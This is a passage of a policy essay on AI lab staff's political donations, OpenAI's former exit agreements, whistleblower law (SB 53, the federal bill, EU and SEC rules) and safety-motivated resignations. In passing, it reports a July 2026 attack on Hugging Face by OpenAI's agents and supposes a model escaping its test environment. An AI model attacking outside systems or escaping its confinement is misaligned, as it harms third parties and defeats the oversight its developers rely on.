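Anthropic has given far more political money than its staff have. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that the company gave Public First Action $20 million in February, and Reuters reported that it had given at least $40 million by October. Sledge notes that Anthropic gave the money on the condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections.

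The condition may have less effect than it appears to. If Public First Action had planned to spend $5 million of other donors' money on public education, Anthropic's gift could pay for that and free the $5 million for campaigns. A nonprofit that can't make elections its main activity can also spend more on them when its budget for other work grows. It isn't public whether Public First Action did either. In June it said it had raised $80 million in total, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so most of its money by then came from donors other than Anthropic.

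Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic's $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026) reported that Anthropic also gave $900,000 to Democratic committees and a voter turnout group in California just before the November election. Federal law bans companies from giving to federal candidates, but California lets them give to state parties. A company might make such a gift for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting good relations with the party that runs its home state.

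### The Bores and Wiener races

Bores lost the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district in June, although Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. Some of his direct donors may have got money back, because a candidate who loses a primary can't keep donations meant for the general election without the donors' agreement.

Supporters of regulation interpret the race differently. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, one of the groups behind the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that he also thought it telling that Leading the Future didn't celebrate the result. But Bores also had $15 million of favourable advertising,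 which could explain a rise in the polls without any backlash.

Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco seat in November, beating Connie Chan, a fellow Democrat whom Pelosi had endorsed. Public First had moved $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. This was about ten times what staff of the three labs gave him directly. He was already a prominent state senator known for laws on housing and other issues, so he may well have won without any of this money. Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026) quoted his victory statement, in which he promised that people and "not massive corporations" would make the decisions, including on AI.

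Neither man adopted his position on AI to attract these donors. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, before any of the gifts in Mission Local's data. Staff were rewarding legislators who already agreed with them. Such donations can change the law only if they change who wins or encourage other politicians to take similar positions.

### What the November results show

Public First's candidates won 10 of their 17 congressional races. Leading the Future's won 41 of 48, with two races undecided when Bloomberg counted. These win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats. A group that backed 40 certain winners and eight candidates with even chances would expect 44 victories without affecting any race. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending by late October had gone to contested general elections.

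The industry side did badly in races where its money could have mattered. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI super PACs backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Her count combines the two industries, though, and the crypto super PAC Fairshake alone spent $166 million, so most of the wasted money probably wasn't about AI.

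All five of the candidates whom Guardrails Alliance opposed lost. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that the group had raised $11.7 million by October between its super PAC and its nonprofit. A national swing to the Democrats could explain the defeat of Aaron Flint, a Republican in Montana, but not that of Representative Jimmy Gomez in Los Angeles, who lost to a fellow Democrat, Angela Gonzalez-Torres. Guardrails Alliance spent $300,000 supporting her, but Gomez might have lost anyway, since he had only narrowly held the seat in 2022.

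Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee donors that candidate's support on a bill either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

### Whether safety money frees candidates to speak

Some donors care less about electing particular people than about stopping industry money from scaring candidates into silence. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began giving after watching Leading the Future raise money, because he didn't want a repeat of 2024, when crypto spending shaped what most candidates said about crypto. On this view, Bores's defeat was partly a success, because the money behind him showed other politicians that they would have support if they took on the tech companies. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026) draws this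 argument from a Politico investigation.

Candidates did speak out about the industry. According to ynet, 659 Democratic campaign advertisements mentioned data centres in the 2026 elections, up from none between 2020 and 2024. But those advertisements followed public anger, and most voters who dislike a data centre have probably never thought about audits of frontier models. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would fear being on the wrong side of voters more than they feared pro-AI spending. If he is right, candidates would have felt free to criticise the industry even without the safety donors. The donors' money may have mattered more early in 2026, when Leading the Future was still spending heavily and the public mood was less clear.

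Money from groups that favor safety regulation can intimidate candidates too. Gold (2026) reported in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* that Guardrails Action, the nonprofit allied with Guardrails Alliance, warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety regulation. A candidate who thinks a bill is badly written might keep quiet about it after such a letter. Curi reported that some Democrats have also warned that Guardrails Alliance, by opposing members of their party, could help elect Republicans who are less inclined to regulate AI.

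After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, answered the group's critics by saying that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate" and that any group, staff member or "failed candidate" serious about safety should build a broad coalition. The Democrats will have 56 seats, so a bill needs at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Leading the Future had supported more than 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans by October. Public First also gives to both parties, and it supported Representative Celeste Maloy, the only Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act.

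The reply doesn't address the criticism that Leading the Future's money makes such a coalition harder to build. The 60-vote rule also favours whichever side wants less legislation. Donors who want a federal law need a majority in the House, 60 senators and the president's signature, while those who want to stop one need only 41 senators. A dollar given to block a bill therefore probably has more effect than a dollar given to pass it.

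### AI wealth on both sides

Campaign finance reformers object that people who grew rich from AI are funding both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action told The New Republic that, given the choice, "none of these PACs would exist". But since the Supreme Court permits them, he preferred that some of the money support regulation.

The rivalry between the two networks doesn't fully answer the objection, because both may ignore options that neither group of donors likes. Both support some safeguards and promote AI, and they disagree mainly about whether a federal law should displace state laws. No network with comparable funding represents voters who want a permanent ban on the most powerful systems or a tax on the labs' profits. Guardrails Alliance partly fills this gap by campaigning on workers' rights, but it has much less money.

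Voters can still act without either network. Gage reports that they decided 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres against the industry.

Donations from staff will probably matter more in the next elections. Leading the Future plans to keep spending in the 2028 campaign, and most Anthropic employees could not freely sell their shares until the company went public in November. If one in a hundred of them gave as much as the five who funded Public First, they would give about $23 million in total, nearly as much as the Brockmans gave to Leading the Future.

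## Secrecy agreements and whistleblower law

Equity lets some lab staff pay for political campaigns. A company can also use it to keep people quiet, as OpenAI did with departing staff until May 2024.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which barred them from criticising the company. The clause lasted for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed would violate it, according to a Vox report that Willison (2024) quoted on 17 May. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. A separation letter gave them 60 days to sign a release of claims if they wanted to keep their equity. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post, dates the practice to at least 2017 and adds that signers took on unlimited personal liability for any later harm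 to the company's finances or reputation.

Unlike ordinary vesting rules, these documents threatened staff with the loss of shares they had already earned. Business Insider reported that a California employment lawyer called the threat "egregious and unusual". OpenAI could also apply pressure without cancelling shares. When one departing employee refused to sign, the company threatened to bar them from selling their equity, according to a follow-up Vox report discussed in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Shares that a person couldn't sell in the company's tender offers might be worth nothing to them for years.

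*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he left in 2024. A departing employee who believed OpenAI's documents would have expected to lose the whole sum, whereas a 2% risk of losing $2 million is an expected loss of $40,000.

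Sam Altman apologised within days, saying that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Leaked documents made his claim not to have known harder to believe. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms. One, from April 2023, set up the holding company for staff equity and gave it almost unlimited power over the shares. His signature doesn't prove that he knew about the provision, since a chief executive may sign incorporation papers without reading every passage.

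On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. It released most of them from their non-disparagement agreements, according to Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), and promised to remove the clause from its standard paperwork. According to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, the release didn't cover people with mutual clauses, which also barred the company from criticising them.

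OpenAI may never have cancelled a share, but the threat of it could still keep former staff quiet. Before May 2024, a legislator who noticed how rarely former OpenAI staff criticised the company could not tell whether they were satisfied or bound by contract.

In October 2024 OpenAI published a policy on how staff can raise concerns, and Anthropic promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. California law has limited the contracts themselves since January 2026. Labs rarely publish their employment agreements, though, so outsiders mostly learn the terms from people who leave. Ordinary confidentiality agreements also remain in force, and they may prevent former employees who are now free to criticize a lab from revealing the test results behind their criticism.

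### Why reports of lawful dangers get little protection

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken the law. That works reasonably well in banking or tax, where detailed rules forbid most of the conduct that worries insiders. But few binding rules cover frontier models, so an engineer may believe that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or escape its test environment without being able to name a law her employer has broken.

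No single federal law covers all whistleblowers. Government employees may report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if it breaks no rule, but private-sector staff are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Sayidali and colleagues found that most state laws have the same limit, with New York as an exception. They use the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a test case. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw the attack and warned a government agency.

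Safety laws partly solve this problem even if they don't mention whistleblowers. Once a statute requires labs to publish and follow a safety plan, a lab that doesn't follow its plan breaks the law, and ordinary whistleblower protection applies to anyone who reports it. Staff who persuade legislators to pass such laws therefore also gain more freedom to speak.

### One report under California's SB 53

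SB 53 includes protections written for AI lab staff. Suppose an engineer at a large lab in San Francisco finds a serious flaw in the software that isolates AI agents during security tests, and her manager won't delay the tests.

The law first requires a whistleblower to be a "covered employee", someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs security tests probably qualifies, but a contractor probably doesn't, and neither does a colleague who notices a flaw while building a billing system. That colleague could still use California's general whistleblower law, but only to report a breach of law.

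The engineer then needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. SB 53 sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If she had foreseen only a break-in at another company, as happened in July, her report might well not have met that threshold.

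The second ground is that the company has violated SB 53 itself. Large developers must follow the safety framework they publish and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If her employer had promised in its framework to isolate agents during tests and then failed to do so, she could report that. Sayidali and colleagues criticise SB 53 for its high threshold but don't mention this second ground, so they understate how useful the law is. Staff at a lab with a vague framework would still have little to report, because this ground depends on how much the company has promised.

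Under SB 53, a covered employee may take her report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or another covered employee with the power to investigate. The law doesn't protect her if she goes to a journalist or to a state senator who is drafting a new AI bill. California's general whistleblower law does protect people who give information to a public body holding a hearing, but only if they are reporting a breach of law. Neither law clearly protects an engineer who reveals confidential evidence to show legislators why current rules are too weak.

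SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to let covered employees report concerns anonymously within the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. Colleagues may still be able to guess who made a report if, for example, only five people work on the software in question and one of them has already complained to the manager.

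If the company dismisses her, she can sue, but she has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This burden matters because employers seldom admit to retaliation and can usually find some fault in an employee's work. A judge may issue a temporary order against the company during the case, and may make it pay her legal fees if she wins. SB 53 has no special provision for lost equity, so she would presumably have to prove that loss like any other.

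A dismissal in January 2026 shows how narrow SB 53's whistleblower protection is. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Whatever the reason for her dismissal, concerns about child safety would probably not have met the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

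From January 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about reports from covered employees. That should give the first indication of how many employees use the law, although a low number could mean that staff have little to report or that they don't trust the process.

### The federal bill

The main federal proposal, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would cover many more people. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and four other senators. Its sponsors wanted to counter the chilling effect of labs' severance and secrecy agreements, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025).

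The bill protects current and former employees and contractors, whatever their job, who report violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced AI system, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that they don't have to prove anyone broke a law.

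That wording covers only a failure to respond to a danger, not the danger itself. If the engineer in San Francisco wrote to a regulator on the day she found the flaw, the company could argue that it hadn't yet had a chance to respond. She would have a stronger case after her manager refused to delay the tests.

The bill lets her report to managers, regulators, law enforcement and any member of Congress. She could therefore show evidence to a congressional sponsor of an AI bill, but SB 53 wouldn't clearly protect her if she gave the same evidence to a state senator. She would have no such protection for speaking to the press.

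To challenge a dismissal, an employee would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if it hadn't decided within 180 days. The bill allows up to six years to file the court case, but the initial complaint falls under the rules of an aviation law, which allows only 90 days. An employee who relied on the six-year limit might miss the 90-day deadline.

If she won, she would get her job back with her seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. The bill doesn't specify whether stock counts as back pay, and the amount she receives depends heavily on how a court treats it. If she earned $400,000 in salary and $1 million in vesting stock each year, she would lose $2.8 million over a two-year case. Doubling only the salary would give her $1.6 million, while doubling both would give her $5.6 million. A court that didn't count the stock as back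 pay could still include it in her other losses.

The bill would also have made a threat like OpenAI's much harder to enforce, since no contract could have waived these rights or forced an employee into arbitration first. Its ban on retaliation would have covered the terms of "post-employment", which might include a former employee's access to share sales. But OpenAI's clause also banned public criticism, which the bill would not have protected.

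Congress has had the AI Whistleblower Protection Act for more than 18 months. The Senate referred it to the committee on health, education, labour and pensions, whose chairman received a letter of support from 22 groups, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Senators Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Like other unfinished bills, it will lapse in early January.

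Another federal bill could reduce the protection that staff already have. In September, Saxena reported that Representative Lori Trahan's office said the package behind the FRONTIER Act would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan later offered to preserve stronger state laws. If Congress displaced SB 53's safety duties but left its whistleblower sections in place, the duties would no longer apply, so staff could not report breaches of them.

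### Europe and the securities regulator

Since August 2026, the EU's general Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff. They can report within the company or go straight to the authorities. They can also speak publicly if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent, which neither SB 53 nor the federal bill allows. If a whistleblower claims retaliation, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason.

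The directive protects people who report broken rules, but the AI Act's rules are broad enough to cover many dangers. Developers of the most capable general models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", so failing to deal with a serious danger can be a breach. It is less clear how much the directive helps an engineer at an American company in San Francisco, since she would probably bring any claim for unfair dismissal in an American court.

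The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales, pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected when their tips lead to sanctions of more than $1 million. The federal AI bill includes no such payments.

The SEC can act only on breaches of securities law, but a company can commit one by lying to investors about a danger, even if the danger breaks no safety rule. For example, a researcher who believed that Anthropic's prospectus had hidden a specific known danger could report suspected fraud. Federal law also forbids retaliation against employees of listed companies who report fraud on shareholders, and this protection now applies to Anthropic's staff. OpenAI is still private, but it too can break securities law by misleading investors.

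SEC rules also ban agreements that hinder people from contacting the SEC. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the agency that OpenAI's contracts had made staff waive their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' rights to make such disclosures.

| Law | Who may use it | What they may report | To whom | Main remedy or reward |
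|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Court orders and legal fees |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, federal, not passed | Current and former staff and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, failure to respond to a danger | Regulators, police, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
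| Whistleblower Directive, EU | Staff, contractors, shareholders, applicants, former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or authorities, and in some cases the public | Set by each member state |
| Securities law, US | Any individual with original information | Breaches of securities law | SEC | 10% to 30% of the money collected |

### Acting together and taking part in politics

Most lab staff who try to influence legislation do so without reporting secrets. They sign letters, complain to managers as a group or support candidates, and laws other than whistleblower law cover these activities.

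The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects private-sector employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the protection can cover appeals to legislators on subjects that affect people's interests as employees. "A Right to Warn", the 2024 letter against retaliation and secrecy agreements, probably qualifies because it was about working conditions. A letter asking the government to slow AI development is less clearly protected. Its signers could argue that automated AI research threatens their own jobs, but most seem to have signed out of concern for the public.

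Staff can also lose this protection by attacking their employer's product. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets calling their station's programmes second-rate. The technicians were in a pay dispute, but the leaflets didn't mention it. Engineers who together publicly called their company's model dangerous, without connecting this to their working conditions, might also lose protection.

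The act excludes supervisors, including anyone who uses independent judgment to assign work, discipline people or direct them. Many senior researchers lead teams, so the act may not cover them, though being hard to replace gives them some protection. Its remedies are also modest. The National Labor Relations Board can order reinstatement and back pay but can't fine an employer, and an employee generally has six months to file a charge.

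In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that employers may not even offer non-supervisory employees severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses. OpenAI's exit agreements would have been vulnerable under that ruling, at least for those employees. Staff can't count on such rulings lasting, because new presidents appoint new board members, who often reverse their predecessors' decisions.

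California law gives more protection to donations and campaigning. Since 1937 it has barred employers from controlling their employees' political activities or threatening dismissal to influence them. The state's Supreme Court decided in 1979 that political activity includes promoting a cause as well as supporting a candidate. The law doesn't exclude supervisors, so OpenAI couldn't lawfully dismiss a research manager in San Francisco for donating to Alex Bores or for supporting SB 1047 in her own name.

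The protection doesn't cover leaking confidential documents in support of the same cause, and it would be harder to use against a manager who quietly gave someone a smaller stock award. An engineer in California therefore has fairly strong legal protection for publicly supporting a safety bill, but may have very little for explaining from inside knowledge why the bill is needed.

### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

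There are too few AI whistleblowers to study statistically, so *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) looks at other industries. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Fraud and safety violations were the most common kinds of wrongdoing. Beri and Baker spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews and news reports. Where the sources lacked information, they gave a range. For example, 17 of the 30 whistleblowers certainly suffered retaliation and three more may have, so the range is 57% to 67%.

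At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and about four-fifths of these insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Their median age was 44, and most had good careers to lose, as many lab staff do.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had some moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Feared retaliation | 43% to 83% |
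| Doubted that anyone would act on the report | 40% to 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57% to 67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20% to 30% |
| Received death threats | 13% to 23% |
| Career suffered | 43% to 57% |
| Career benefited | 17% to 30% |

Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went to an outsider. If lab staff behave similarly, many of those who use SB 53's anonymous internal channel will later go to the authorities unless the company acts. Only four people sought anonymity, and two were later identified.

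These figures can't show what makes people report wrongdoing, because the sample includes nobody who stayed silent and only people whose reports had some effect. Beri and Baker acknowledge this and note that famous cases probably include too few anonymous whistleblowers. The true rate of retaliation across all reports could also be well below 57%, because dismissals and death threats make the news, while reports that a manager quietly acts on rarely do. Even without these biases, a figure of 57% from a sample of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 73%.

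The figure for moral motives is also open to some doubt, because whistleblowers have good reason to present themselves as principled, although Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case to allow for this. Another study, of people who had reported drug companies, also found that integrity, justice and altruism were their main motives, even though they stood to receive 15% to 25% of any money recovered.

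### Whether awards could offset equity

Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers. Money was a motive in only 27% of the cases they studied, but just four of the 30 people used a legal process that could have paid them, so the figure is weak evidence of how staff would respond to a large award. They cite a review of experiments which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. The evidence is mixed on whether payment weakens moral motives.

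A whistleblower award has to be large to offset the risk of losing equity in a lab. Suppose an engineer thinks she has a 30% chance of losing $2 million in unvested stock if she reports her employer, and that her report has a 20% chance of leading to a fine. Her expected loss is $600,000. If her award were 30% of the fine, the fine would have to be $10 million to offset that loss. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, so for a single violation her award would be at most $300,000, with an expected value of $60,000.

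The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue for breaches by developers of general-purpose models. For a company earning $33 billion a year, that is nearly $1 billion, and an award of 10% of that fine would be far larger than most employees' shareholdings. But the EU doesn't offer such awards. A state or federal award programme would therefore offer little to well-paid lab staff unless legislators also raised the fines. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers more than the SEC's 10% to 30% if fines stay low. The award must still be smaller than the fine, or a company and an employee could arrange a violation and split the profit.

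Payments also attract bad tips. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people. Critics say it has only 30 to 50 staff to sort them, or roughly 500 to 830 tips each. An office for AI would probably get far fewer tips, but it would need people who understand frontier models to judge them, and the labs pay such people much more than governments do.

False reports do the most damage when they lead to fines. Suppose an agency fines 40% of the labs that break a rule and 5% of those that obey it, and the fine is $100 million. Breaking the rule raises a lab's expected fine by $35 million. If awards brought in better information, so that the agency fined 60% of offenders and 10% of innocent labs, this deterrent would grow to $50 million. If the agency were overwhelmed and fined 50% and 30%, it would shrink to $20 million. Whether awards help therefore depends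 largely on how well the agency can check the reports it receives.

The labs' main worry is that staff will leak trade secrets. Anthropic raised this concern when it asked California to narrow SB 1047's whistleblower protections, and OpenAI accused the three people it dismissed in October 2026 of mishandling sensitive information. The risk is real, because a description of a security flaw could help someone steal a model. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how a company's systems work. Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that whistleblower protection can counter this secrecy, particularly where legislators are reluctant to regulate.

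Awards might reduce public leaks if staff could earn them only by going to a secure government office. Federal law gives people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law can't rely on this immunity. The federal whistleblower bill doesn't clearly fix this, since it protects only "lawful" acts of disclosure and doesn't mention trade secrets. Congress could extend the immunity to confidential reports of a substantial and specific danger.

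Awards would not correct unconscious bias. If an engineer's shares have led her to believe sincerely that a model is safe, she has nothing to report, however large the award. A whistleblower who may receive 30% of a fine also gains financially if the company is fined, so legislators would have to allow for that interest as well.

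## Resignations and dismissals

Whistleblower law covers little of what lab staff most want to tell the public, so some of them resign before they speak. Someone who has left can criticise the company without risking her next promotion or stock grant. If she gave up money to leave, legislators have more reason to believe she is sincere.

An employee who resigns no longer sees new test results, and her knowledge of the models goes out of date as the company trains new ones. In Hirschman's terms, she has given up voice for exit, so she can no longer object in a meeting before a release. A confidentiality agreement will usually stop her from sharing the details she remembers.

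Staff who leave a lab may also acquire new interests. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than humans, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks, and Anthropic competes with OpenAI partly on its reputation for safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also left OpenAI, went on to run the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that would probably attract less support if people stopped worrying about AI. Taking these jobs doesn't show that either man was insincere, since people who already worry about AI tend to look for such work.

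### Kokotajlo, Saunders and SB 1047

William Saunders, a researcher, left OpenAI in February 2024, and Kokotajlo left two months later. Both said they had lost trust in the company to develop AI safely. Kokotajlo also risked losing nearly $2 million of vested shares, which he said was about 85% of his family's wealth, by refusing to sign the exit agreement. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, because he couldn't have known that OpenAI would soon promise not to cancel anyone's vested shares. He presumably kept his shares after that promise, so he may have held a large stake in the company he was criticising.

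On 22 August 2024, a day after news that OpenAI opposed SB 1047, Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of California's legislature. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they said they were "disappointed but not surprised" by the company's position. They accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4 early in India, in breach of its own safety procedures, and of dismissing a colleague partly for raising security concerns.

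They then answered OpenAI's objections to the bill. The company wanted federal rules instead, but the federal proposals it cited would not have protected whistleblowers or stopped a company from releasing a foreseeably catastrophic product. OpenAI had already voluntarily promised to do most of what the bill required. They responded to the warning that developers would leave California by noting that OpenAI had warned of the same thing over Europe's AI Act but had stayed. Moving also wouldn't exempt a company, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state.

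A legislator could check most of the letter's claims without trusting the two former employees who wrote it, because they linked many of their factual claims to news reports and public documents. The letter therefore contained little new inside information. Their experience at OpenAI mattered more for their judgment that the company would not keep its voluntary promises unless the law required it to. Their claim that OpenAI's objections were not in good faith is harder to check, since both men had left months before the company took its position on the bill.

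OpenAI replied that the letter mischaracterised its position. The legislature passed the bill within a week, though it was already heading for a vote. Newsom vetoed it in September.

### The challenge to OpenAI's restructuring

The former staff who opposed OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 came closer to getting what they wanted, without a new law. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and the company planned to end that control so that it could raise money more easily. In April 2025, twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, asked a federal court to consider their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They argued that nonprofit control was essential to OpenAI's mission and that its leaders had used that control to recruit them. OpenAI answered that the nonprofit would remain and that the mission would stay the same.

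Later that month, former staff joined academics and others in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and said it had decided this after talking to civic leaders and the offices of both attorneys general. When the restructuring went ahead in October 2025, the nonprofit received about 26% of the company and kept the power to appoint its board. Delaware's attorney general also obtained a commitment that directors would put the mission ahead of shareholders' profits when deciding on safety and security.

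The former staff probably had less influence than the attorneys general, who had legal power over the nonprofit and were already examining the plan. But the former staff could describe what OpenAI had told recruits, which few outsiders knew, and this kind of knowledge doesn't go out of date when the company trains a new model. Any who still held OpenAI equity were arguing against a plan that would probably have made that equity more valuable. One of the twelve had moved to Anthropic, so his interests were less clear.

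### A departure from Google DeepMind

Alex Turner, a safety researcher, left Google DeepMind over a contract with the Pentagon. He objected to how a customer might use AI, which the state safety laws hardly address, since they don't regulate whom a lab may serve. Google's shares trade publicly, so a researcher who leaves can sell any that have vested. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, noted that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had done so after years of work and presumably after their stock vested.

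### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon had much less time to build up shares in his employer. He was a 27-year-old British researcher who had spent about three years on pretraining, mostly at OpenAI, and had been at Anthropic for four months. On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation on X, writing that neither company was acting responsibly and that AI's own developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

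Coxon told Mills that Anthropic staff had to stay for six months before any stock vested, so he left two months too early to receive any. He hasn't said how large his grant was. If it was $4 million and vested evenly over four years, two more months would have brought him $500,000. He also gave up the chance to earn the rest, but that would have taken another three and a half years of work. Most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires when Anthropic went public in November, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026).

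Coxon kept his OpenAI shares, which may be worth a great deal if OpenAI goes public. At Stanford on 9 November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked him whether the shares undermined his credibility. Coxon called them "blood money" and said he liked money, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. After people mocked him online, he pledged to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations but didn't say which ones, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

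Coxon's OpenAI shares are a poor explanation for what he said. He wants to slow both companies down, which would probably reduce the shares' value. Someone trying to protect them would have criticised only Anthropic. The New Republic wondered whether his announcement was a cry for help, a personal-branding stunt or a marketing gimmick, and thought it impossible to say. He certainly gained fame, but he would have had little reason to give up Anthropic shares in order to promote the company.

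His sincerity is more convincing than his evidence. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but expected it to, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He had joined Anthropic for its reputation for safety and found its efforts genuine, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which drew on a Wall Street Journal interview. He objected that no company could safely build AI with broadly superhuman abilities unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down. That is a prediction about competition, and four months at one lab gave him only a modest advantage in making it.

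Two months later, Coxon said that a trend Anthropic had shown investors was a major factor in his resignation. The company's chart of how efficiently it trained its models had a rising line but no numbers on the vertical axis. Coxon said the trend showed progress speeding up. Omar Khattab, an MIT researcher, called the chart empty of content because a footnote said the points were approximate and only illustrative. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026) reported that Coxon wished he could discuss the absolute figures but said he wouldn't break his confidentiality agreement. Without those figures, legislators have to take his word for the most important part of his argument.

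### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

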